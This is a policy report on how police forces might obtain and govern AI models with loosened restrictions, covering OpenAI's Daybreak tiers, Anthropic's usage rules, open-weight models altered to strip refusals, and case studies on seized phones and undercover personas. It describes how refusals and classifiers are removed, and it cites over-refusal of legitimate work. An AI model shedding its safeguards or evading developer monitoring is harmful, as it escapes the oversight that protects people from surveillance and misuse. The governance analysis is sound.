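# Accountability requirements for law enforcement use of less-restricted AI models

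## What less-restricted AI models are and how police can get them

Companies that build large AI models hold back some abilities from the public versions. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, will normally refuse to write a program that steals the passwords saved on someone else's laptop. The companies loosen these limits for some customers, increasingly including government bodies, after checking who they are and what they want the model for. A police force, like a bank's security team, might want such access because the public model declines some legitimate work. Police might also want help that a bank wouldn't ask for, such as following a suspect through several databases.

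A less-restricted model is an AI model, or a configuration of one, that carries out requests the public version refuses or blocks. Two customers can use the same model under different limits, and a company can loosen one kind of limit while leaving the others in place.

Accountability requirements are the conditions on that access: who approves it, what officers may do with it, what records they must keep, who reviews those records and what happens after misuse. Police forces have faced similar questions with cell-site simulators (devices that imitate a phone mast to locate phones), licence plate readers, face recognition and phone-hacking kits. Because less-restricted AI is so new, most of the evidence about which conditions work comes from those older tools.

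### The four layers of restriction

Trained refusals, safeguard classifiers, the usage policy and account monitoring limit what members of the public can do with a model.

Developers build trained refusals into the model itself, so it declines certain requests wherever it runs. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares how two of its models respond to a request for a Mac program that bypasses Keychain (Apple's password store) and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, refuses. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, starts to give a method.

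Safeguard classifiers are programs outside the model that screen requests or answers and block some of them, regardless of how the model itself would respond. OpenAI runs them on cybersecurity requests and admits that they also block legitimate defensive work. Because they are separate from the model, the company can switch them off for one customer only.

A usage policy is a contract that sets out what customers may do with a developer's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who sends a request to a Claude model, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or another firm's product. Customers agree not to make prohibited requests, but the contract itself doesn't prevent the model from answering them.

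Developers monitor accounts to detect requests that break their rules. Anthropic has a team that looks for violations and can warn a user, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. Monitoring works only if the developer has records to review, and some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of their requests or the model's answers.

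OpenAI has published one measurement that separates the effect of removing classifiers from the effect of removing trained refusals. Its staff wrote a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several security flaws into a break-in, bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights, and counted how often each model responded. "Daybreak" is OpenAI's access programme for security work, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red.

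| Model and tier | What OpenAI has loosened | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Classifiers on cybersecurity requests | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained refusals, in part | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained refusals, much further | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers raised the response rate by half a percentage point, and retraining the model raised it by another 93. Blue may still help with milder work that the classifiers interfered with, such as taking apart a piece of malware, but the test probably includes little of it. OpenAI designed the test to show what the Cyber model adds, so it chose requests that Sol is trained to refuse. The test also counts responses without measuring their quality. On another OpenAI test, which requires the model to find a flaw and write it up, GPT-5.6-Cyber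 did worse than Sol.

Still, the gap is large enough to matter when drafting a contract, because the phrase "reduced safeguards" could describe either model. A police force that asks for "the filters off" could get a model that refuses 98% of the hardest requests, while the specialist model refuses 5%.

Waiving a clause of the usage policy changes whether a request breaches a contract, and switching off monitoring changes whether anyone outside the agency can notice the request. Neither changes how the model behaves, so these percentages would stay the same.

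### Withheld capabilities and withheld uses

Writing a working exploit (code that uses a security flaw to break into a system) is a capability that developers withhold from nearly everyone, and a classifier can often recognise a request for one. Tracking a named person is a use of ordinary capabilities, such as reading posts, matching names across records and putting events in date order. The public version of the model does the same tasks for historians and accountants, and a request to sort messages by date looks the same whoever sends it. Developers can therefore guard capabilities with refusals and classifiers, but they depend much more on the contract and on monitoring to control uses.

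Most of what is distinctive about police work falls on the side of use, and there Anthropic has written the more detailed rules. Its current policy forbids customers to use Claude for:

- making or suggesting decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute, sentence or release;
- tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics, online activity, communications or associations, whether live or from old data (facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations are all named examples);
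- building or improving surveillance tools for those purposes;
- unmasking anonymous account holders, or compiling dossiers on people, in order to surveil or harass them;
- inferring emotions, outside medical and safety uses, or working out race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data;
- any law enforcement application that violates civil liberties or human rights.

Police and courts may use Claude for legal research and analysis unless the work serves a forbidden purpose. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the company had reworded its law enforcement rules without changing what they allowed, and that "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases" were still permitted. The line between analysis and suggesting whom to investigate is not obvious, and a crime analyst could cross it often in ordinary work.

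Anthropic's policy prohibits using Claude for police and criminal justice decisions, even if a person reviews its output. A detective who acts on Claude's list of suspects breaches the policy even after checking the list carefully. For loans, hiring or public benefits, by contrast, customers may act on an AI recommendation if a qualified person reviews it and the person affected knows that AI was involved.

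OpenAI's rules are less restrictive than Anthropic's. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, contrasted Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority is allowed. Police could therefore need a special exception from Anthropic but not from OpenAI for the same task.

Some police tasks run into both kinds of limit. Breaking into a seized phone requires a withheld capability, and it is also a withheld use, because Anthropic's hacking rules depend on the consent of the system's owner. A warrant gives the police authority over the phone but not the owner's consent, so on a plain reading a force with a valid warrant would still break the policy. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems and data that the customer owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test or analyse. OpenAI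 has not said whether a court order counts as authorisation. It might, but a force would be unwise to assume so, because OpenAI describes the whole programme as defensive.

### Trusted access programmes

In a trusted access programme, a developer loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is better documented, and it matters most for police because OpenAI has opened it to all levels of government.

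The Blue tier is for defenders who find and fix flaws, analyse malware or respond to break-ins. The Red tier adds the specialist Cyber models, for customers who test security by attacking it with permission. OpenAI's description of Blue has changed slightly. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Blue removed the system-level guardrails. On its current help page, it describes both tiers as having "reduced refusals" and says most existing safeguards still apply under Blue. Customers can't tell from the phrase "reduced refusals" which layer of safeguards is off.

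As of November 2026, Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On OpenAI's more recent and more capable models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue customers get the same safeguards as the public, and only Red reduces them.

The access controls are fairly thorough on paper. OpenAI lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. An individual applicant needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations have separate onboarding requirements, so police officers may not need the keys unless their force asks for them. Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. The newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and works only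 from network addresses on an agreed list.

Daybreak is still off after a customer is approved. The customer's administrator has to enable it for chosen groups of staff or, where the customer's own software calls the model, for each approved project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then also has to turn it on before making a request. This arrangement is good for accountability because a person has to take each step that reduces protection.

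On models before GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that calls the model from an enabled project without specifying a tier gets the highest tier available to it. From Terra onward, the default is standard safeguards. A police force with software built on one of the older models could therefore be sending every request in less-restricted mode without anyone having decided to.

OpenAI also forbids customers to resell Daybreak or build it into products for others, and it reserves the right to refuse access to a paying customer. Approval does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI handles separately.

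### The September 2026 offer to governments

In April 2026, government bodies still had to go through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reported that OpenAI was opening the programme to vetted government offices at every level, from federal to local. Gold contrasted this with Anthropic, which was releasing Mythos, its own model with strong hacking abilities, only to a tightly controlled group.

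OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (10 September 2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. OpenAI is extending the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. It approves "every verified government entity" for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, and government defenders can request Red at the full price. OpenAI also waives the ordinary ChatGPT licence fee of $15 per user per month. The agreement runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, and OpenAI puts the eligible workforce at about 23 million people.

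The wording covers a city police department, which is part of local government, as well as a sheriff's office or the FBI. However, OpenAI does not name police in the announcement. It has in mind people who defend the networks of hospitals, utilities, transport and emergency services, a description that fits a police force's IT staff well enough but not its detectives.

A police force once had to show both that it was genuine and that it had a suitable purpose, but for Blue, showing that it is genuine now seems to be enough. OpenAI's help page still says that approval is not automatic. "Verified" may involve more than confirming that a force is genuine, or the page may be out of date.

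Blue gives police little new capability, given its scores on the hard requests and its lack of effect on the latest models. It doesn't relax the usage policy, so it gives police no new permission to monitor anyone. But a force can get its first less-restricted setting without ever explaining to an outsider why it needs one. OpenAI is unlikely to take on that oversight later, since it says in its principles for national security partnerships that it is "not the right institution" to oversee government use of AI.

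### Contracts and models made for governments

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change the usage rules for one customer. In 2024 Anthropic announced its first exceptions of this kind, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The examples it gave were analysis of human trafficking, analysis of covert influence campaigns and early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on using Claude for weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking.

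The clause in today's policy is broader and no longer limits exceptions to foreign intelligence. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract's limits and the safeguards adequate. As written, the clause would allow an exception for a police force. Anthropic alone makes the decision, and it has no duty to publish the terms or disclose that a contract exists.

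The limited evidence suggests that Anthropic has been reluctant to relax its rules for law enforcement. Two senior officials told Albergotti in September 2025 that the company had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. They said it was also limiting what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. The officials spoke anonymously and were clearly annoyed, and Anthropic declined to comment. Their complaint that the company never defined "domestic surveillance" still has some merit, because an agency can't train its officers to follow a rule whose limits are unclear.

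OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon takes another approach by tying a restriction to existing law. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a term that rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". This is a real limit for the US military, which the act keeps out of most civilian policing. But domestic law enforcement is the ordinary business of a police force, so the same term in a police contract would forbid almost nothing that the law doesn't already forbid.

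Developers also build some models for government from the start. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a set of models for agencies that work in classified environments. They "refuse less" when the material is classified, and they are better at reading intelligence and defence documents, at some languages and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic has published no figures on how much less they refuse, or on whether the difference extends beyond classified material. It mentions no police use and names no customers. Parts of the FBI could qualify because it is both a police agency and a member of the US intelligence community, but an ordinary police force could not.

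OpenAI likewise offers "custom models for national security" on a limited basis, under a programme that also serves state and local government. Products made for government don't always have looser limits. ChatGPT Gov, which an agency can run in its own Microsoft cloud, helps with security standards such as CJIS, the FBI's rules for handling criminal justice data, but it is still subject to the ordinary usage policies, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Gov* announcement.

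### Police suppliers and altered open-weight models

Many officers will use these models through products sold under another company's name. Truleo, for example, sells an assistant that officers can talk to, and that drafts their reports and answers questions about department policy. In a press release on Police1, a news site for police, Truleo's chief executive called the product a collaboration with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that it runs with reduced refusals. Other suppliers sell products much closer to investigative work. Massive Blue, for example, sells AI-run personas that police use to talk to suspects online.

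OpenAI's ban on building Daybreak into products should keep a supplier from passing the looser settings on to police customers, although OpenAI directs firms with outside customers to a separate partner programme. The bigger difficulty is that police may not know what AI a product contains. The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI had raised this concern about commercial products, because buyers can't verify the AI in them without technical details they don't normally get. If the FBI can't find out, a force of forty officers is unlikely to unless its contract requires the supplier to disclose the AI.

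The last route, using an open-weight model, needs no supplier's permission. Anyone can download the model's files, run it privately and alter it, including to remove refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, looked at 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety behaviour and tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests, such as criminal instructions and election disinformation. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified ones with 80.0%. Size made no difference to how well the alteration worked, and some models with 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) matched or beat others with 70 billion. More than half of the modified models came in a format meant for consumer hardware.

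The 80.0% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 95.0%, because OpenAI's requests were different and much more technical. Complying more often also does not make a model better at the job. Accountability is hardest with this route, because the refusals are largely gone, no classifier runs unless the agency installs one, and the developer has no account to monitor or close. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but whoever wrote it cannot see them. The only remaining controls are those the police force imposes on itself, and a member of its staff could set up the model on a decent desktop computer without a purchase order.

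### What police are known to use

No public evidence shows a police force or the FBI using Daybreak Blue or Red, Claude Gov, a tailored Anthropic contract or an altered open-weight model for police work. Public sources show only that these routes exist and that the wording of one of them, the September offer, covers police forces.

This silence is only weak evidence that police do not use such models, because the public record would not show it if they did. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases. The FBI's grew from 19 entries in 2024 to 50 in 2025, 27 of them for law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). All but one of the high-impact entries used systems from unnamed vendors. Three facial recognition entries listed 2025 deployment dates, although the FBI had reportedly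 used the technology for years. The federal inventories do not cover state and local forces.

The FBI counts far more AI use cases than it has published. Katie Noyes, its chief AI officer, told a conference in 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved use cases, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). A spokesperson said that the unpublished ones would appear in the next annual inventory. By 2 October, the director, Kash Patel, was putting the number above 140, according to Casiano's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026).

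Patel has also claimed that AI use at the FBI has risen by 605% since he took over, a figure that Ferreira (2026), in *Kash Patel says that AI use at the FBI has increased*, called seemingly unsupported. It may come from the number of AI use cases, which rose by 605% from 19 in 2024 to 134. If so, it measures how many projects the bureau has approved, not how much officers use them. In the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks*, Patel said that he had "every major tech company embedded into the FBI". That may well be true, but the remark does not identify any model or the terms on which the bureau has it.

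Noyes says the FBI builds its use cases to be "model agnostic" so that it can "plug and play" as better models come out. It gets many of its models through cloud providers, partly because buying direct costs too much, and runs some work on its own premises. This is sensible purchasing, but it also means that the model behind an approved use case can change while the approval stays the same, so a less-restricted model could replace a standard one. An internal AI review board tests each use case, but the FBI has not said whether the board repeats its review when the model changes. None of the nine high-impact systems that the FBI disclosed in January 2026 as already in use had completed the risk management steps that federal rules require, and the Department of Justice missed the 3 April deadline for finishing them.

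## Deciding whether a police task justifies fewer restrictions

A police force that wants a less-restricted model should be able to point to a piece of work that the ordinary model won't do. OpenAI apparently doesn't ask verified government bodies for this before granting them Daybreak Blue, so a force has to set itself the test. It can do so in five steps:

1. Name the task narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether a given request falls within it. "Investigative support" is too broad. "Summarise the messages on a complainant's phone in a harassment case" is about right.
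2. Find out which layer blocks it: the trained refusals, a safeguard classifier, the usage policy or account monitoring.
3. Test whether the ordinary model, or a narrower tool, would do the job.
4. If neither will, loosen the blocking layer only, and only for the staff who do that task.
5. Record the requests that failed, the alternatives tried and the results.

Identifying which layer restricts a task takes some care. In a trained refusal, the model usually declines in an ordinary answer, while a classifier tends to stop the request with a notice from the service. A request that breaches the usage policy may produce no warning, because the model simply answers it. When a Daybreak customer reports that a legitimate request is still blocked, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the product, the time, the request's ID and a short redacted description of the task. A police force that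 kept those details for every failure would already have most of the evidence that it needs fewer restrictions.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that police should use a general-purpose model only where no tool built for the single task is viable, and should record why none is. A fair comparison would run, say, fifty requests from closed cases through each option. The results become outdated when the developer updates the model, because a newer version may no longer refuse requests that the older one refused.

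The nearest public example comes from health. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, so the agency could point to specific failures. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to enable uses that suited the agency's mission and expertise.

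### Naming the task and its risks

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes police tasks at a useful level of detail. It divides the criminal justice system of England and Wales into eight stages and identifies 15 tasks in the first four, from community policing to the charging decision, that a language model could plausibly do within five years. The list draws on published research and an earlier survey of AI tools in the system, and leaves out general office work. The tasks include transcribing a witness interview, redacting documents, searching video for a described person and listing the legal points that a statement has not yet covered.

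None of the 15 tasks requires a model that can hack, and a public model will probably attempt most of them. A police force that says it needs a less-restricted model for everyday investigation should therefore have to specify which task it needs the model for.

Calder and colleagues then looked at how each task could wrongly advance or stop a case. They found the existing lists of AI risks too general for this, so they grouped risks by what an observer can check. Of the 17 risks, seven concern a tool's outputs, three its inputs, two its evaluation and five the way it is engineered and supplied. They illustrate the risks with 42 examples, some of them real. In a trial by Hertfordshire police, a tool wrote in a witness statement that a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview.

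The team did not estimate how likely each risk is and gave little attention to benefits. A police force can use the list to decide what to test, but it will need its own test results to decide whether to go ahead.

### Summarising abuse messages

Suppose a detective has 6,000 messages from a harassment case, full of threats and slurs, and a public model refuses to summarize them. The model's trained refusals are probably blocking the request, perhaps along with a classifier. The contract is less likely to be the problem, as long as the summary doesn't suggest whom to charge.

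A refusal is safer than an unnoticed change to the text because the detective can see that the tool has failed. Calder and colleagues warn that safeguards can also drop profanity from a transcript or summary, and that a translation tool can rephrase offensive language. The result looks complete, but the missing words may be the ones that prove the offence. If the witness later quotes them in court, the defence can point to the mismatch. The team doesn't measure how often this happens, and newer models may handle such messages well, so the force has to test the model on its own material.

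The narrower option is to have a search tool or the ordinary model list the numbers of the messages that seem to contain threats, and the detective then reads the originals. Calder and colleagues likewise ask why developers can't present the relevant material raw instead of rewriting it. If this works without refusals, the force doesn't need a less-restricted model for the task.

If it doesn't, there is a good case for loosening the refusals on abusive content that the user supplies, while leaving the cybersecurity safeguards and account monitoring on. The police already hold the messages lawfully, and the change gives them no new way to collect others. But a setting that narrow would be hard to get. Daybreak covers cybersecurity and wouldn't help, so the force would need a special arrangement like the health agency's. An altered open-weight model would be easier to get, but it would have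 far more refusals removed than the task requires.

### Extracting data from a seized phone

A request for help with a locked phone combines two tasks, unlocking it and making sense of its contents, and only the unlocking could need a cyber model. Many forces already own phone-hacking kits or can send the device to a laboratory, so a cyber model is worth considering only when those kits can't open the phone.

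Blue is the wrong tier for breaking into a suspect's phone, since OpenAI reserves exploit development for Red. On either tier, the force wouldn't know whether OpenAI accepts a warrant as authorisation. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", and a judge's order looks like proper authorisation. But Daybreak is a defensive programme, and breaking into a phone does not defend it, so the force should get OpenAI's answer in writing before it applies.

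Another reason for caution is that a warrant covers one phone, but a working exploit will often open every phone of the same model running the same software. Whoever holds the exploit could use it without a warrant, and it could be stolen. Calder and colleagues add that by the time of a trial, the version of the tool that the police used may no longer exist, and there may be no expert able to explain it.

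The answer for an ordinary force should be no. A specialist laboratory might be able to justify using Red if it has OpenAI's written agreement and strictly controls any exploit produced. Reading the phone's contents once it is open is a separate task and should go through the five steps on its own.

### Running undercover online personas

Here the model plays a fictional person and talks to a suspect. Some suppliers already sell this service to police. Ordinary models can play characters, so the conversation's subject or the contract is more likely to be the obstacle. A model may refuse when the conversation turns to buying drugs or to sex with a child. Anthropic forbids tracking people through their communications without consent, and a suspect who doesn't know that he is talking to the police has not consented. OpenAI does not rule out investigations, but it will not support domestic uses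 of its models to "fabricate, manipulate, or falsely substantiate evidence". A persona that talks someone into a crime he wouldn't otherwise have committed comes close to that.

In this case the refusals are useful because they may stop a persona from proposing the crime itself, which is where a human undercover officer would need the most judgement. Persuasiveness adds to the danger. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

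The narrower alternative is for a trained officer to write the messages and use the ordinary model for slang, translation and keeping the persona's story consistent. If the model refuses to translate an obscene message, the force can loosen that restriction for the same reasons that apply to abuse messages. It is hard to think of evidence that would justify letting a less-restricted model run the conversation alone. If a force wants the model to write the messages, an officer should at least approve each one before it is sent.

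### The argument for a pause

The five steps depend on a force being able to learn something useful from testing a model. Relins and Birks doubt this and want police to pause all operational use of general-purpose AI, with or without loosened restrictions.

Safety checks for police AI developed around systems that do one job with a known right answer, such as face matching. The developer of a face-matching system can measure how often it errs, compare the error rates by race and examine which features of an image drive a match. The system outputs a score, so it is clear where its part ends and the officer's begins. To build the system, the developer had to define the task and gather correct answers, and much of the safety work followed from that.

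Officers can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing one prompt. A summary has no single right answer, so it has no simple error rate. Bias can appear in word choice, for instance if a model calls one group "aggressive" where it would call another "distressed". The reasons a model gives for an answer may have little to do with how it reached that answer. Officers also can't rely on clumsy writing to reveal a mistake, because these models write fluently even when they are wrong.

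Relins and Birks argue that the two usual remedies, expert evaluation and officer review, also fail. Experts have no agreed criteria for evaluating the model, and an officer can find what a summary left out only by working through the original material, so the summary saves no time. They also reject relaxing the checks for "low-stakes" work, because a supervisor may later read a routine incident summary when deciding whether to protect a child.

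Relins and Birks would end the pause once researchers have methods for testing models on particular police tasks and enough findings to describe how the models behave. An independent regulator would decide when that point had come. It could refuse permission, and could require a new evaluation whenever the model changed. One objection is that police have always managed uncertain technology through procedure. Relins and Birks reply that the size of a face matcher's uncertainty is known, but nobody yet knows how to characterise a general-purpose model's uncertainty.

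Some other research weakens Relins and Birks's case, although none of it was written as a reply. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the sort of police-specific test that they find missing. Lee, Kim and Kim wrote 75 questions and reference answers from Korean police manuals, put the questions to versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, and had police experts and an AI judge score the answers. They kept the five of 15 candidate measures that best matched the experts' view of quality, including factual accuracy and completeness. The models' answers fell well short of the reference answers, which is also a reason not to skip testing. At least one method therefore exists, although it tests knowledge of procedure and not the handling of evidence, and the models are now old.

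Calder and colleagues are more optimistic about practice. They expect codes of practice to deal with most of the engineering risks in time, and note that an imperfect tool can still be better than the alternative. If a force has more video than anyone could watch, a search that misses some frames is more useful than no search.

The argument about human review is weaker in that example, because an officer can check a video frame or a numbered message in seconds. Checking that nothing was missed is still slow, but the officer doesn't have to trust the model's account of what it found. The argument is much stronger for summaries and risk assessments, where the model's wording replaces the source.

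Even ordinary models pose this danger. In 2025 West Midlands Police relied on partly inaccurate intelligence in the decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match. Human review did not catch one false item in time. The chief constable later told a parliamentary committee that the item had come from Microsoft Copilot, and that the force had believed it came from a Google search.

A complete pause would be hard to enforce when any officer can open a chatbot. A pause on less-restricted models alone would disrupt police work far less, since no force is publicly known to depend on one. It could be lifted task by task as test results become available.

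### Who should decide within a force

The detective who wants the material should describe the task but shouldn't decide whether it justifies an exception. Technical staff can identify the blocking layer and run the comparison. A senior officer who isn't involved in the investigation can then approve or reject the request, and someone outside the force should be able to overrule an approval. A small force may have to borrow the technical staff from a larger one.

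The public can also take part in this decision before police buy an AI tool. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day meeting in Britain of 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics. In small mixed groups, they graded 13 uses of AI as green (minimal checks), amber (specific contexts with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy).

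All four groups that graded the prediction of reoffending marked it red, and they objected to the idea itself, not to how well the tool worked. Three of five groups rejected AI advice on whether to continue an investigation. All three groups that graded live facial recognition marked it amber. The groups weren't hostile to AI in general, and they kept asking whether a tool worked and who would benefit. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race, so the grades don't represent public opinion. But the method is cheap, and a force could use it to grade its own list of tasks.

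### Whether governments or companies should set the limits

A police force may decide that a task is justified but find that the developer still forbids it. The argument for letting governments decide is that voters can remove them and courts can review their actions. Companies are not accountable to voters or courts in the same way. In September 2025, officials complained that Anthropic banned domestic surveillance without defining it. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* reported that they also worried the vague wording let the company enforce the rule selectively, for political reasons.

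The Pentagon took the argument furthest. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the customer use the model for anything the law allows. Anthropic already let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop all its remaining restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

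Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic had suggested in negotiations that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. If that account is right, the worry about dependence was reasonable. A police commander also couldn't run an urgent search for a kidnapped child if each exception required a call to the supplier.

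Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August, the District Court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. It found that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request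 was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that says no. Neither ruling requires a developer to sell without limits or an agency to accept a developer's limits. The California court noted that the department is free to choose another vendor, and a police force is free to do the same. But the appeals ruling makes refusal riskier for a developer that also wants defence work, so such a developer may hesitate to refuse a federal police agency.

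The case for developer limits is strongest where the law lags behind the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Police could always read one person's public posts, for example, but they lacked the staff to read a whole city's. With a model, they could read them all without breaking any law, and an "any lawful use" term would allow it.

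Anthropic also cited reliability, saying that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended and could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions. A developer is well placed to judge reliability because it has tested the model more than anyone, but it has no similar advantage in deciding how much surveillance a democracy should accept.

Developer limits can also be weaker than they look. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its usage policy there by technical means. Claude Gov has a component that scores prompts for risk, but the component can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. If a police deployment were built the same way, the developer would have to rely on the force's promise to follow its ban, with no way to check.

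OpenAI leaves most of these decisions to governments but keeps some limits of its own. Its principles for national security partnerships, which also cover law enforcement, commit it to uses that benefit people, to partners that share its values, to stronger democratic institutions and to human judgement in important decisions. Some intrusions on privacy, it says, are for accountable governments to decide. It will not support:

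- mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring, using inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage people, retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights, and falsified evidence;
- high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, such as an automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or surveillance;
- the use of force without appropriate human judgement and accountability;
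- uses that evade the law, oversight or accountability.

The first item depends heavily on the word "unauthorised", and a government can authorise a great deal. OpenAI plans to clarify its principles through precedents, like case law, but it promises to share them only within the company. Its most useful commitment for police is that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. Read plainly, that would exclude a force with no independent reviewer.

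Police can comply with limits set by both elected bodies and AI developers. A legislature or city council can decide which uses it accepts, and the developer can say what its model is not fit to do. A developer's objection on political grounds deserves less weight once an elected body has specifically considered the use and allowed it. Most legislatures haven't considered these uses, so for now the developer's limits are worth keeping.

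### Assessments that the law requires before use

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. A police force must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, with some exceptions.

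The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a police force should check which date applies before planning around either.

Article 27 may not cover the three cases above. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes profiling people during investigations, predicting offending and evaluating the reliability of evidence. Summarising messages could fall under one of these if the summary assesses a person or a witness, but unlocking a phone probably doesn't, and a persona may not either. A force that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a user's.

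For US federal agencies, memo M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, expected benefit, data quality, and effects on privacy and civil rights. The FBI had not completed these steps for its nine disclosed systems.

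An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary, but it still grants the exception to itself. The Policing Project's *White House AI Policy*, a commentary on the memo's 2024 predecessor, criticised the same weakness and called for agencies to provide verifiable evidence that a tool would not cause harm.

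The federal memo doesn't cover state and local police, who do most U.S. policing. In Britain, Jorgensen and colleagues note, the rules for police AI are mostly voluntary. Neither Article 27 nor the memo specifically requires a new assessment when a model's refusals are loosened, so a force's own rules should treat a switch to a less-restricted model as a new use.

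## Setting limits on targets, tasks and sharing

Once a force has decided that a task justifies a less-restricted model, it has to write down what its officers may not do with the model. A rule that they must use it "appropriately" is too vague to enforce. Each limit should be specific enough that a reviewer who has never met the officer can tell from the log and the case file whether the officer kept to it.

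A police force needs to specify which tasks are never allowed, whom officers may not target without further grounds, which decisions a human must make, and which data or results may not leave the force. The testable wordings below are suggestions that a force's lawyers would have to fit to local law.

| Kind of limit | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks never allowed | "No inappropriate surveillance." | "No one may use the model to name an unknown person from a photo, a voice or a writing style, or to score how likely someone is to offend." |
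| People not to be targeted without more | "Officers will respect the right to protest." | "No query may select people because they attended a protest, work as journalists or reported a crime. A query about someone the officer knows to be a journalist, or about a victim in the case, needs a senior officer's written approval naming the suspected offence." |
| Decisions a human must make | "A human stays in the loop." | "Before any stop, search, arrest or charge that draws on the model's output, a named officer opens the source material and records which items support the decision." |
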